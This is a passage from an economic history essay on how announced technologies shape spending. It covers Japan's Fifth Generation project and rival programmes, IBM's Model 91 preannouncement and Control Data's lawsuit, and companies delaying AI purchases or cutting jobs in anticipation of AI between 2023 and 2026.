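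Foreign governments had reason to take the plan seriously. A state-backed chip project that began in 1975 had helped Japanese firms catch up with American ones, and Fujitsu announced an advanced memory chip in 1978. The proposed budget was also large, at about £700 million over ten years. The project eventually received ¥54.15 billion (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*), less than a fifth of the proposed sum at 1982 exchange rates.

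### Britain's Alvey programme

The British delegation came home convinced that the Japanese were serious about their plans. In January 1982 a four-day workshop, attended mainly by officials and academics, proposed a £250 million programme centred on AI. Later that month the heads of Britain's main electronics and computer firms met the delegation and asked for a committee of inquiry, which John Alvey of British Telecom chaired. On 28 April 1983 the government approved a five-year programme of £350 million, of which the state would pay about £200 million.

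Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, wrote that the British government had set up his committee in response to the Japanese programme. In July 1982 a minister told Parliament that the term "fifth generation" came from Japan and that the technology would probably be very important to British industry, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of debates. When Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the British programme, he cited "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983).

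But Keliher, who interviewed 61 people involved, found that researchers had wanted such a programme before the Tokyo conference. Professors Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski were already lobbying for AI funding. In September 1981 the state research council planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke, an executive at the electronics company GEC who chaired one of the council's committees, and a colleague decided that the best defence was to propose a national programme needing far more money. The Japanese plan gave them a reason for it that ministers could understand.

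The budget also drifted away from what Japan had announced. Keliher gives the sums that the workshop proposed in January 1982 and those that Alvey's committee proposed that autumn:

| Area | Workshop | Alvey committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | £65 million | £90 million |
| Software engineering | £30 million | £70 million |
| Demonstration projects | £30 million | £58 million |
| Making computers easier to use | £5 million | £44 million |
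| AI research | £30 million | £26 million |
| Computer-aided chip design | £45 million | £25 million |
| Other | £45 million | £39 million |
| Total | £250 million | £352 million |

The total grew by £100 million, but the share for AI research, which was central to the Japanese plan, fell to 7 percent. Large chip makers had seats on the committee. The universities, where most British AI researchers worked, had one seat, which the committee added after its first meeting. The industrialist responsible for the section on chips mostly edited a draft that his colleagues had already prepared for a European programme.

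Jenkin also told Parliament that the public money would "not add to existing allocations", so the announcement in Tokyo did little to raise planned British spending. But it probably explains why a government that disliked industrial subsidies approved a joint programme with industry within eighteen months.

### ESPRIT, conceived before Tokyo

Historians often count the European Community's ESPRIT programme among the responses to Japan's plan, which the dates only partly support. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived it in 1979. Worried that European firms were losing ground to American and Japanese ones, he brought together twelve large manufacturers to plan joint research. In May 1982 they submitted the final proposal for a five-year programme, which Keliher puts at £900 million.

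Keliher concludes that ESPRIT was in no way a response to the Fifth Generation project. That is right about its origin, but governments approved it after the Tokyo conference, when it was easier to argue that Japan was a threat. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven, by contrast, claims in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research, because European companies and universities had previously had little contact. Davignon's group was already meeting by 1980, so the Japanese plan can at most have sped up that change.

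### Japan as an argument in Washington

In January 1983 American electronics firms founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a jointly owned research company. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe it as an attempt to gain the advantages of Japanese cooperation without the government running it. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the damages that such ventures could face under antitrust law. MCC's founders were responding to Japan's joint research in general, including its successful chip project, not only to the Fifth Generation.

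The larger American response came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (28 October 1983), proposed spending about $600 million over five years. The programme was meant to produce three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders run a naval battle. In the summary and opening chapters, DARPA justified the spending by defence needs and recent progress in AI, and did not mention Japan.

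In Congress, however, competition from Japan was the most effective argument for the programme. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as part of the answer. Anthony Battista, a senior congressional aide, urged DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

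Cooper and Robert Kahn believed in the Japanese threat less than in their other arguments for the programme. Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had conceived the programme, thought that chips, computer designs and AI software were ready to advance together. Cooper wanted weapons that would suit President Reagan's military build-up. Both would probably have asked for money without the Tokyo conference, but fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to give them about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on top of DARPA's existing computing budget.

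### Why a doubtful threat can still loosen budgets

A government can reasonably act on a rival's announcement even if it doubts the rival will succeed. If ministers see a one in ten chance of success, and think that success would cost their own industry £10 billion, the expected loss is £1 billion. A £200 million research programme is then worth paying for if it would prevent more than a fifth of that loss.

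Each new state programme can give rival governments a reason to start their own. In the parliamentary debate on the Alvey programme, for example, the MP John Grant asked whether Britain could compete with the state-backed programmes of Japan, France, West Germany and the United States.

The calculation depends on guesses, and the people best placed to supply them are usually the researchers and companies that would receive the money. They have reason to overstate both the rival's chances and what a programme could prevent. This differs from a company announcing a machine early to keep customers from buying a competitor's, as IBM's rivals accused it of doing with the Model 91.

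### What Japan had built by 1992

MITI extended the ten-year project by a year to finish and evaluate the work. By the end, ICOT had built five parallel computers and a programming language for them, KL1. Its researchers had also written a database system, a legal reasoning program and a theorem prover. The fastest machines passed 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the original target. But they could not converse or translate as MITI had promised, and the computer makers found no market for them.

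One reason was that ordinary computers improved quickly. A special machine might be ten times faster than an ordinary one when engineers design it. If it takes three years to build and ordinary machines double in speed every eighteen months, it will be only two and a half times faster when it goes on sale, and two years later it will have no lead. Ordinary computers also sold in far larger numbers, and those sales paid for further improvements. ICOT's workstations kept falling behind the ordinary computers on the market.

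Logic programming also proved hard to spread over many processors. When several rules might answer a question, an ordinary logic program tries one and goes back to the others if it fails. Keeping track of these unfinished attempts across hundreds of processors takes a lot of computing time. KL1 therefore made the machine commit to one rule as soon as that rule passed an opening test, and drop the rest. If the chosen rule led nowhere, the machine could miss an answer that followed from its facts. Programmers had to write their rules to prevent this, which removed much of the simplicity that had made logic programming attractive.

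A further difficulty was that people had to write the knowledge down. To translate the English word "bank", a program needs a rule to distinguish rivers from money, then more rules for a bank of switches or a pilot who banks to the left. Each exception can conflict with earlier rules, and ordinary conversation contains more exceptions than anyone can list. Computers learned to translate and converse well only decades later, by finding patterns in huge amounts of text.

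### The collapse of the market for AI machines

Private companies sold similar technology in the 1980s. Their main product was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from a specialist, such as an engineer who diagnoses faults. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, which were designed to run Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox sold these machines, and companies and laboratories had bought perhaps 7,000 by 1988.

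Some of the industry's money came from the state programmes. Roland and Shiman report that three young companies won Strategic Computing contracts: Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which sold expert-system software, and Thinking Machines, which built parallel computers. Fear of Japan had helped to enlarge the budget that paid for these contracts, although expert systems had also attracted buyers on their merits.

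In the late 1980s cheaper workstations became fast enough to run Lisp programs well, and rule-based software appeared for general-purpose computers, so customers no longer had a reason to buy specialised Lisp machines. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. Sellers of expert systems had to move their products to ordinary computers, and their customers found that large sets of rules were costly to keep up to date.

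Thinking Machines lasted a little longer before collapsing in 1994. Its first computers had up to 65,536 very simple processors, but by the early 1990s it was building machines around commercial processors that other companies also used.

### Whether the money was wasted

MITI's own evaluation committee credited the project with major contributions to computing, but the committee had a strong interest in justifying what the ministry had spent. Treleaven considers the original plan the most valuable part of the project. The planners had gathered information from the best researchers worldwide, built a consensus about the future and passed the result on to Japanese industry. This was a real benefit, but MITI had it before ICOT opened.

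*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the best-known logic programming language, makes a broader case for the project, citing advances in parallel computers, databases and theorem proving, a generation of researchers trained in fields that Japan had neglected, and funding schemes abroad that still exist. It also says that researchers outside Japan ended up doing the work on running Prolog itself in parallel.

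The training of researchers is limited evidence that MITI chose well. ICOT employed about 100 young engineers, and almost any research project of that size would have trained as many. MITI's defenders would need to show that these engineers learned more from working on logic machines than they would have from, say, writing better software for ordinary computers.

It is also easy to exaggerate how much the project wasted. Its annual cost never exceeded 1 percent of the Japanese electronics industry's research spending, so the country's computer industry did not depend on its success. The planners were also right that computers would need many processors working at once, but they were about twenty years early. Single processors kept getting faster until the 2000s, when heat limited further gains and manufacturers turned to parallel designs, including the chips now used in AI data centres. The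 industry developed these designs mostly by improving ordinary and graphics processors, so ICOT deserves little of the credit.

The Fifth Generation failed as an industrial project, and its research was respectable but expensive. Its foreign rivals had a similar record. Strategic Computing did not achieve machine intelligence either, and DARPA turned its stronger parts into a programme for faster computers. By the end of 1986 the Alvey programme had committed £150 million to projects involving 115 firms. Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a committee of officials, academics and administrators then asked for $1.5 billion to continue the work. Alvey and Strategic Computing together cost more than three times as much as the Japanese project.

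Some of the institutions outlived ICOT. MCC continued until 2000, and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, which Ericsson helped found in 1985 in response to ICOT, still does research under a different name.

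## IBM's Model 91 and the buyers who waited, 1964 to 1973

An announcement can also stop people from spending. In 1964 Control Data was selling the 6600, the fastest computer in the world, when IBM promised a faster one, the Model 91. Some customers decided to wait for it. IBM delivered the first Model 91 almost three years later and built only a handful. Control Data sued, claiming that IBM had announced the machine to stop customers from buying the 6600.

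A preannouncement is a seller's public promise of a product, made well before the seller can deliver it. People in the computer business call the product vaporware if it arrives very late or never, whether the seller was bluffing or tried honestly and failed.

### IBM's promise and the machine it delivered

Many of the dates come from *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971 part 2* (1980), a history that the economists Mancke, Fisher and McKie wrote for IBM's defence in a later government lawsuit. Its judgments favour IBM, but the internal memos it quotes often do not.

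Control Data first made the 6600 public in July 1962 and presented it at a press conference in August 1963. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, then asked his managers how a laboratory of 34 people, "including the janitor", had overtaken IBM's vast research effort. IBM had been working on a very fast computer since 1961 and planned to deliver it in 1966 or 1967. After Watson's complaint, the company gave the project more money and staff.

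In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could run the same programs. The manager responsible for the list of models thought the fastest one was not far enough along to include, so IBM mentioned it only in a footnote. On 17 August IBM announced it as the Model 92, which it never delivered. In November it added the Model 91, which had better memory.

The IBM department that normally tested products before an announcement did not endorse either model because it could not yet run its usual tests. IBM said it had to tell future users about such a machine early because engineers needed to design it with them. In December 1964 IBM cut the price of a memory unit for the Model 91 and one other model to make its bids more competitive. Its sales staff were apparently already offering the Model 91, which no customer would receive until 1967.

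The first Model 91 was nine months late. Its circuits had a fault that appeared only after engineers had assembled many components in a working machine. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center received the computer in October 1967, according to michalbrennek's *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*, research notes for a blog on computing history. IBM built 15 Model 91s, four of them for its own use. It also built two of a related model for NASA.

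### How many sales Control Data lost

Time's *Computers*, a 1968 article on the lawsuit, put Control Data's losses at up to 50 sales. Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign* describes IBM's announcements as "drying up" Control Data's sales. Control Data eventually built 94 6600-type computers and 121 smaller relatives. If IBM's promise permanently prevented 50 sales of the 6600 type, Control Data lost about a third of the 144 it could have made.

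That figure is probably too high. Some customers who waited in 1965 may have bought a 6600 later, and the final total includes them. Time also reported that Control Data took longer than expected to fix the faults in its own machine, which gave customers another reason to wait. William Norris, who ran Control Data, later testified that the 6600 had been particularly successful.

A delayed sale can still seriously harm the seller. Control Data was losing money while it fixed the 6600, and it needed the income then. IBM could wait because it made almost three quarters of the industry's sales.

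### Why buyers wait for a machine they doubt

Suppose a laboratory would gain 40 from buying the computer on sale today, after paying for it. A rival promises a better one next year that would be worth 60. The laboratory discounts next year's values by 10 percent because it would have no computer in the meantime. If the new machine does not arrive, the laboratory can still buy the old one then.

Waiting is worth 60/1.1, or about 54.5, if the new machine arrives, and 40/1.1, or about 36.4, if it does not. The laboratory stands to gain 14.5 and to lose 3.6. If p is the chance of on-time delivery, waiting is better when

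(60p + 40(1 − p)) / 1.1 > 40

which is true whenever p is above 20 percent. A laboratory that thinks the promise will probably be broken, and puts the chance of delivery at 30 percent, should therefore still wait. A seller can stop sales without persuading many people.

This is the option value of waiting, and it is large here because the laboratory can limit its loss by buying the old machine next year if the promise fails. If the old machine were no longer on sale by then, the laboratory should wait only if the chance of delivery exceeded 73 percent.

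The required chance also depends on how long the wait is and how badly the buyer needs a computer:

| Buyer's situation | Chance of delivery needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| One-year wait, 10 percent discount | 20 percent |
| Two-year wait, 10 percent discount a year | 42 percent |
| One-year wait, 30 percent discount | 60 percent |
| One-year wait, 10 percent discount, old machine withdrawn | 73 percent |

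IBM's original schedule implied a wait of a little over two years for the Model 91, so its customers needed more trust in the seller than those in the one-year example. Once they had waited, they could not recover that time, and they faced the same choice again with a shorter wait ahead. A seller who keeps postponing delivery can keep such buyers waiting for years, unless each delay greatly reduces their trust.

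The seller of the old machine can offer a discount. If the laboratory thinks there is an even chance of delivery, waiting is worth about 45.5, so the seller has to raise the value of buying today by at least 5.5. A young company with a product still full of faults may not be able to afford that. Every customer who waits assumes that the old machine will still be for sale next year. If enough of them wait, its maker may go out of business, and they would lose the fallback that made waiting sensible.

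### Waiting for progress in general

Buyers may wait even if nobody has promised them a particular product. In *On technological expectations*, first published in 1976, Rosenberg (1983) argued that economists studying how fast firms adopt new machines had neglected what firms expect to be invented next. Turning down an obviously better machine can make sense for a firm that expects a much better one soon, even if the decision makes the firm look irrational or badly run.

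Suppose a machine costs $10 million and saves its owner $1.5 million a year. If the owner can use it for ten years, it saves $15 million and is a good purchase, ignoring interest. If a better model will make it uncompetitive after four years, it saves only $6 million before the owner has to replace it. Faster progress can therefore slow adoption. If a government pays machine makers to innovate faster, their customers may delay buying.

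Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, studied firms choosing whether to adopt a new technology and found support for the argument that expected improvements delay adoption. Not every buyer waits, however. The laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, had nearly doubled their computing power every year for two decades. They had good reason to expect better computers the next year, but they kept buying because their work could not wait.

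Rosenberg's argument also makes Control Data's losses harder to measure. Scientific customers in 1964 knew that computers were improving quickly, so some of them would have waited even if IBM had announced nothing.

### How a true announcement can do harm

Franklin Fisher, one of the economists who wrote the history for IBM's defence, argued in a 1983 book with his co-authors that truthful early announcements cannot harm competition, because they give buyers better information and a company that breaks its promises loses customers. In their view, "only deliberate falsehood" could be anticompetitive, and it was unlikely because it would damage the company's reputation too much.

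Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found an exception for products that become more useful as more people own compatible ones, because the owners can share programs, spare parts and trained staff. Economists call this a network effect. Customers arrive over time, and those who have bought the old product form its installed base. A new, incompatible product has to attract customers away from that base, and the date of its announcement can decide whether it succeeds.

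Suppose the old product is worth 40 to each owner, plus 1 for every person who owns it, and the new one is worth 55, plus 1 for every person who owns it. If nobody hears of the new product before it goes on sale, 20 customers will already own the old one. The next customer would get 61 from the old product (40 + 21) and 56 from the new one (55 + 1), so they buy the old one, and so does every customer after them.

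Suppose the new product's maker truthfully announces it a year early, and ten of those 20 customers wait and then buy it together. The next customer gets 51 from the old product and 66 from the new, so the new one takes over. The ten who waited have 65 each, 5 more than they would have had. The ten who bought the old product have 50 each instead of 60, and they lose the benefit of every later customer who would have joined them. The 20 customers as a group are worse off by 50, even though the announcement was true and the ten who waited gained by waiting.

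The harm depends on the numbers chosen. If the new product were worth 65 instead of 55, the first 20 customers as a group would gain from the switch. Network effects can also keep people on an inferior old product for too long, and in that case an early announcement can help them switch.

Evidence from video discs supports the first step of the argument, that announcements hold back sales. A study by Dranove and Gandal, cited in *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005), found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

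Network effects were probably weaker for the 6600 than for ordinary business computers, because scientific laboratories wrote many of their own programs. The simpler danger was that Control Data would run out of money while customers waited, leaving them with one fewer supplier whether or not IBM was sincere.

### Late products and deliberate bluffs

Late delivery was common among the largest computers of the 1960s. Burroughs never delivered its B 8500, and Control Data never delivered the 6800, a successor to the 6600 that IBM's managers were already worrying about in October 1964. Mancke and colleagues note that unforeseen problems often delayed advanced computers. We cannot estimate how often this happened from these examples, since people remember the failures best. A late product also does not show what its seller knew when announcing it.

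A 2001 model by Bayus, Jain and Rao, which grew out of the debate over late software, shows when a company can profit by intentionally announcing a product it cannot deliver on time. The announcement misleads rivals as well as customers, and its purpose is to discourage rivals from developing their own products. The model does not estimate how many late products were intentional vaporware.

Choi and colleagues asked when customers can believe an announcement. In their model, a seller knows whether its next product will be good or mediocre, and wants customers to wait for it either way. If it sells only once, it will always claim the product is good, so customers learn nothing from the claim. If it sells twice, a lie the first time makes customers doubt it the second time. Companies with strong research expect to have a good product to sell later, so they protect their reputation, while companies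 with weak research lie. Customers know this and only partly believe what they hear, but on average they are better off with announcements than without them.

Their result leaves out the harm that Control Data complained of. The model assumes that competing firms always supply the old product, so a freeze in sales cannot drive it off the market. It also rules out contracts that make the seller pay if the product disappoints. A buyer spending several million dollars on a computer could ask for such a contract, and a seller's refusal would be a useful warning that the product might disappoint.

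A later paper, also called *Vaporware* (2008), concludes that false promises are profitable only for a seller with a small market share, and only if the promised product is much better than the existing one. A dominant seller would lose too many sales of its current product. Although IBM's dominance seems to clear it of making false promises, the company had few sales to lose among the fastest machines. An internal IBM report from August 1964 found no confirmed orders since June for the three largest models then on offer, and a manager wrote the following March that the 6600 easily outperformed the Model 70 at about the same rent.

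On balance, the evidence is against a pure bluff. IBM started the project before Control Data announced the 6600, spent years on it and delivered working machines. The National Security Agency, which did its own studies of computer circuits, had given IBM reason to think the new circuits would work before the August announcement. The Model 92 looks more suspicious, since IBM announced it after about two months of weak orders and replaced it about three months later. IBM may well have believed it could build the machine and still timed the announcement to hurt a competitor.

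### The settlement of January 1973

Control Data sued IBM in federal court in Minnesota in December 1968. It alleged 37 antitrust violations, including that IBM had misrepresented the status and performance of machines it announced too early, and sought triple damages. One page of the complaint was headed "Paper Machines and Phantom Computers". The Justice Department brought its own case against IBM on 17 January 1969.

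The two companies settled on 12 January 1973. According to michalbrennek, the terms were:

- IBM sold Control Data its data-processing subsidiary, the Service Bureau Corporation, for about $16 million. Analysts thought it was worth about $60 million.
- IBM agreed to buy about $30 million of research from Control Data and to pay about $15 million of its legal costs.
- IBM agreed to stay out of the American data-processing services business for six years.

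The usual estimate of the settlement's total value is $80 million. The discount on the subsidiary, the research payments and the legal costs add up to $89 million, but Control Data had to do the research to earn those payments. The Computer History Museum values the settlement at over $600 million, but michalbrennek thinks this figure confuses the settlement with the damages Control Data originally claimed. The listed terms are much closer to $80 million.

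The settlement also required the destruction of some of the best evidence, a computerised index that Control Data's lawyers had built to millions of pages of IBM's internal documents, with about 75,000 legal analyses. The destruction began on the afternoon of the agreement and ended the next day. Government lawyers had been relying on the index, and a judge later found that IBM had violated his order to preserve evidence. The Justice Department dropped its case in January 1982, calling it "without merit". Neither lawsuit produced a verdict on whether IBM had announced the Model 91 in good faith.

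### Software and AI purchases in 2025 and 2026

Companies buying AI in 2025 and 2026 had reason to consider waiting, because developers released better models every few months. Some evidence shows that purchases slowed, but it points mainly to other causes.

Digital Today, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Regal, a start-up selling AI for customer service, used to close a sale in 60 to 90 days and now typically needs 180. Its chief executive said companies had become noticeably slower to adopt new technology. The article attributes their caution partly to failed trials and costly early rollouts. However, Regal is a single company, and its sales could be taking longer because its customers have grown larger.

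Surveys from the same period show rising budgets. In Bain's *AI Growth Continues, but Some CIOs Are Cutting Back* (2025), 80 percent of corporate technology chiefs planned to spend more on AI the following year. About 8 percent were pulling back because their early trials had not paid off. *AI Adoption in Software Market* (Jain, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of more than 3,300 software buyers, 77 percent of whom were increasing their budgets. The most common reason, given by 42 percent, was to add AI features.

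Fast Forward's *After the Hype* describes a quarter of large companies' AI projects as deferred until 2027, apparently on the basis of a forecast. It attributes the delay to the need to prove returns, organise data and set rules for using AI, and does not mention better models. The claim that firms postponed purchases to wait for a better model therefore rests on anecdote and on what the theory predicts. Rising budgets do not rule out such waiting, since a company can spend more overall and still put off one project.

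The theory predicts a weaker effect for AI than for the computers of 1964. A company that pays for a model by the month can use it now and switch when a better one appears, so it gains little by waiting. IBM and Control Data also rented out their computers, but laboratories often had to rewrite their programs when they changed machines. The nearest equivalent today is a firm that has to build its own system around a model. Suppose the system costs $500,000 to build now, and next year's model is likely to do the same work with $100,000 of preparation. The firm would save $400,000 by waiting, so waiting is better unless the system would earn more than that during the year.

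Buyers are more likely to postpone buying ordinary software than AI itself. A customer offered a five-year contract may insist on a one-year term if it expects an AI agent to replace the program. This fear was behind the fall in software shares in early 2026. Shorter contracts would be an early sign of this and could appear well before any customer left.

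## Layoffs and hiring freezes ahead of AI, 2023 to 2026

An employer who expects a machine to take over a job faces much the same choice as the laboratories that waited for IBM's Model 91. The firm cannot recover the money it spends on hiring and training, so it may leave the post empty until it knows more. Since 2023 many companies have cited AI as a reason for cutting jobs or freezing recruitment, and some executives admit that AI was not yet doing the work. Companies also cite AI for very different decisions, which makes the total effect hard to measure.

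### Four reasons behind one label

Some companies need fewer people because AI already does the work. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its chat assistant was handling as much customer service as 700 full-time agents. Managers in that position can compare the assistant's answers with the agents' and get some idea of what the firm will lose by cutting staff.

Other companies cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. In November 2025, HP announced that it would cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by 2028 as it reorganised around AI. EMARKETER's *AI helped cut costs in 2025 but may hurt future leadership pipelines* lists the plan among that year's AI layoffs. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

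Job cuts can also help pay for AI. Microsoft cut about 9,000 jobs in July 2025, just after a financial year in which it had planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres. The company did not say that the savings would pay for the data centres, so the link is an inference. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, describes the need to fund AI as the main cause of layoffs at technology companies, which have to meet quarterly profit targets while their AI spending rises. On this account, AI can lead to layoffs even if no program takes over the workers' tasks.

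A company may also cut jobs for ordinary reasons and cite AI because it sounds better, a practice critics call AI washing. Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, and its head of personnel told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture. Fortune (2025) found that AI was one of several reasons for that year's cuts at the parcel carrier UPS and the telephone company Verizon, along with restructuring and a need for different skills.

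Several of these reasons can apply to one round of layoffs. Amazon was also spending heavily on data centres in 2025, so its cuts may have helped pay for AI, however its executives described them.

### Counting the cuts that employers blame on AI

The most quoted count of job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it totals the cuts that US employers have announced and records the reasons they gave. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, the highest for that month since 2022. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of those cuts, more than sixteen times as many as in October, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same count.

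The firm began to track AI as a reason in 2023. Subtracting its published totals from one another shows how unevenly the cuts have come:

| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | not available |
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5 percent |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 24 percent |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 6 percent |
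| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28 percent |

AI's share of announced job cuts grew in 2026 partly because other cuts fell. Total announced cuts through November were 41 percent lower than a year earlier, largely because the federal government had dismissed so many people in 2025.

The figures swing widely from month to month because a few large companies can account for most of the total. Consumer-goods makers announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. One plan that runs until 2030 therefore probably accounted for much of the month's increase. The count includes cuts when companies announce them, although the last of the affected workers may stay for another four years or retire in the meantime.

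Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count also depends on employers' own explanations. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that the data she sees does not show AI replacing workers en masse. In November the companies citing AI for job cuts were no longer mainly technology firms. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, said that insurers and makers of consumer products were now linking AI to long-term plans for how they work (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

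The count of announced layoffs is too low in one respect, because it omits companies that simply stop replacing people who leave. Such freezes may matter more than dismissals. A Goldman Sachs estimate quoted in Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* includes both. It estimates that AI reduced US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

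### What 1,006 executives said

In December 2025 Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute, asked 1,006 senior executives whether their companies had changed their workforce because of AI. The executives worked in 11 countries and 32 industries. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, reported the results in the Harvard Business Review, and Work Forward quotes the shares:

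- 39 percent had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI.
- 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI.
- 29 percent were hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI.
- 2 percent had made large cuts related to AI that they had actually put to use.

The first three groups add up to 89 percent. The institute's press release, which HRTechCube's *Study* reprints, compares this figure with the 2 percent, but the 89 percent includes small cuts and slower hiring, while the 2 percent covers only large cuts. For large cuts alone, the figures are 21 percent and 2 percent, still a ratio of about ten to one.

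Executives are well placed to know why their company cut jobs, since they took part in the decision. If a fifth of them say they made large cuts before the technology was ready, that is fair evidence that expectations of AI were part of the discussion. Their answers cannot show how many people lost their jobs, or whether the company would have cut those jobs anyway. Executives may also prefer to say that they acted early on AI than that sales were falling. The institute has an interest in the report's conclusion that companies should train their staff and leaders, because its partner Scaled Agile sells management training.

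Other surveys, including the one by Yotzov and colleagues, find much less job cutting linked to AI. In McKinsey's 2026 global survey, 14 percent of respondents reported that AI had reduced their workforce over the past year. Different samples and questions explain part of the gap. An executive who laid people off in the hope of future savings from AI might report those cuts to Davenport and Srinivasan, but truthfully tell McKinsey that AI itself had not reduced the workforce.

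In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, more than twice the share that later reported a reduction. In 2026, 39 percent expected cuts in the following year. If they overestimate by the same proportion, about 17 percent will make cuts. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99 percent of chief executives expected AI and automation to lead to at least some cuts within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*.

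### Why expecting AI should stop hiring first

Expecting AI is a much better reason to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Suppose a firm spends $40,000 to recruit and train a junior employee, who then brings in $10,000 a year more than she costs. The firm gains $10,000 in total if the job lasts five years, but loses $20,000 if AI takes over the job after two. It should not hire her if it thinks the chance of AI taking over that early is above one in three.

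The firm has already spent the $40,000 on an employee it trained last year. She brings in $10,000 a year for as long as the job lasts, so the firm should keep her until AI can actually do the work, even if it is sure that will happen. Dismissing her now makes sense only for some other reason, such as a need for cash, too little work for her, or a plan to spread a large reduction over several years to avoid mass dismissals later.

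By this reasoning, hiring fewer people, as 29 percent of executives were doing, was easier to defend than cutting staff, as 60 percent had already done. Some of the 60 percent may have cut staff by not replacing people who left. But if most of them dismissed trained workers, expectations of AI are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Layoffs as a message to investors

A publicly traded company has to explain its layoffs to investors, and the explanation affects its share price. The formula that helps explain the fall in software shares also applies here. Suppose a company pays out its whole profit of $100 million a year, investors require a 9 percent return, and they expect profit to grow 4 percent a year. The company is worth $100 million/(0.09 − 0.04), or $2 billion.

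Layoffs then raise its yearly profit to $110 million. If investors believe that AI has made the staff unnecessary, they still expect 4 percent growth, and the company is worth $2.2 billion. If they instead conclude that customers are leaving and expect 3 percent growth, it is worth about $1.83 billion. The same layoffs can therefore raise the company's value by 10 percent or lower it by 8 percent, depending on what investors think caused them.

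Executives have other motives for mentioning AI. Work Forward reports that some do it to frighten the remaining staff into using the technology. Companies that sell AI also want to show customers that it saves money, and attributing their own layoffs to AI is a convenient way to do that. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong thinks that blaming AI is politically safer than blaming President Trump's tariffs.

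Investors know all this, so they should only partly believe companies that attribute job cuts to AI, as computer buyers learned to do with early product announcements. Those announcements were easier to check because a promised product has a delivery date, whereas hardly anyone checks two years after job cuts whether AI does the work of the people who left.

### The German tax advisers

An experiment can avoid the problem of motives by changing what employers believe and observing what they do. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) did this with German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed everyone on the official register, at more than 80,000 addresses, and kept 1,736 usable answers, mostly from owners of small practices. The median practice had nine employees.

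The advisers first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. The economists then divided the advisers at random into four equal groups. One group saw only its own estimates. The other three also saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, covering the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones or all four. All the advisers then gave a new estimate and answered questions about their plans.

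| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Advisers whose first estimate was lower | Average rise among advisers shown all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100 percent | 99.3 percent | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80 percent | 93.9 percent | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62 percent | 97.7 percent | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57 percent | 89.1 percent | 9.3 points |

The information changed advisers' expectations. Those who became more convinced that computers could do the work expected revenue growth 1.6 percentage points higher and profit growth 2.6 points higher, but wage growth only 0.3 points higher. The share planning to adopt AI tools rose 9.4 points from 71 percent, and more planned to train their staff.

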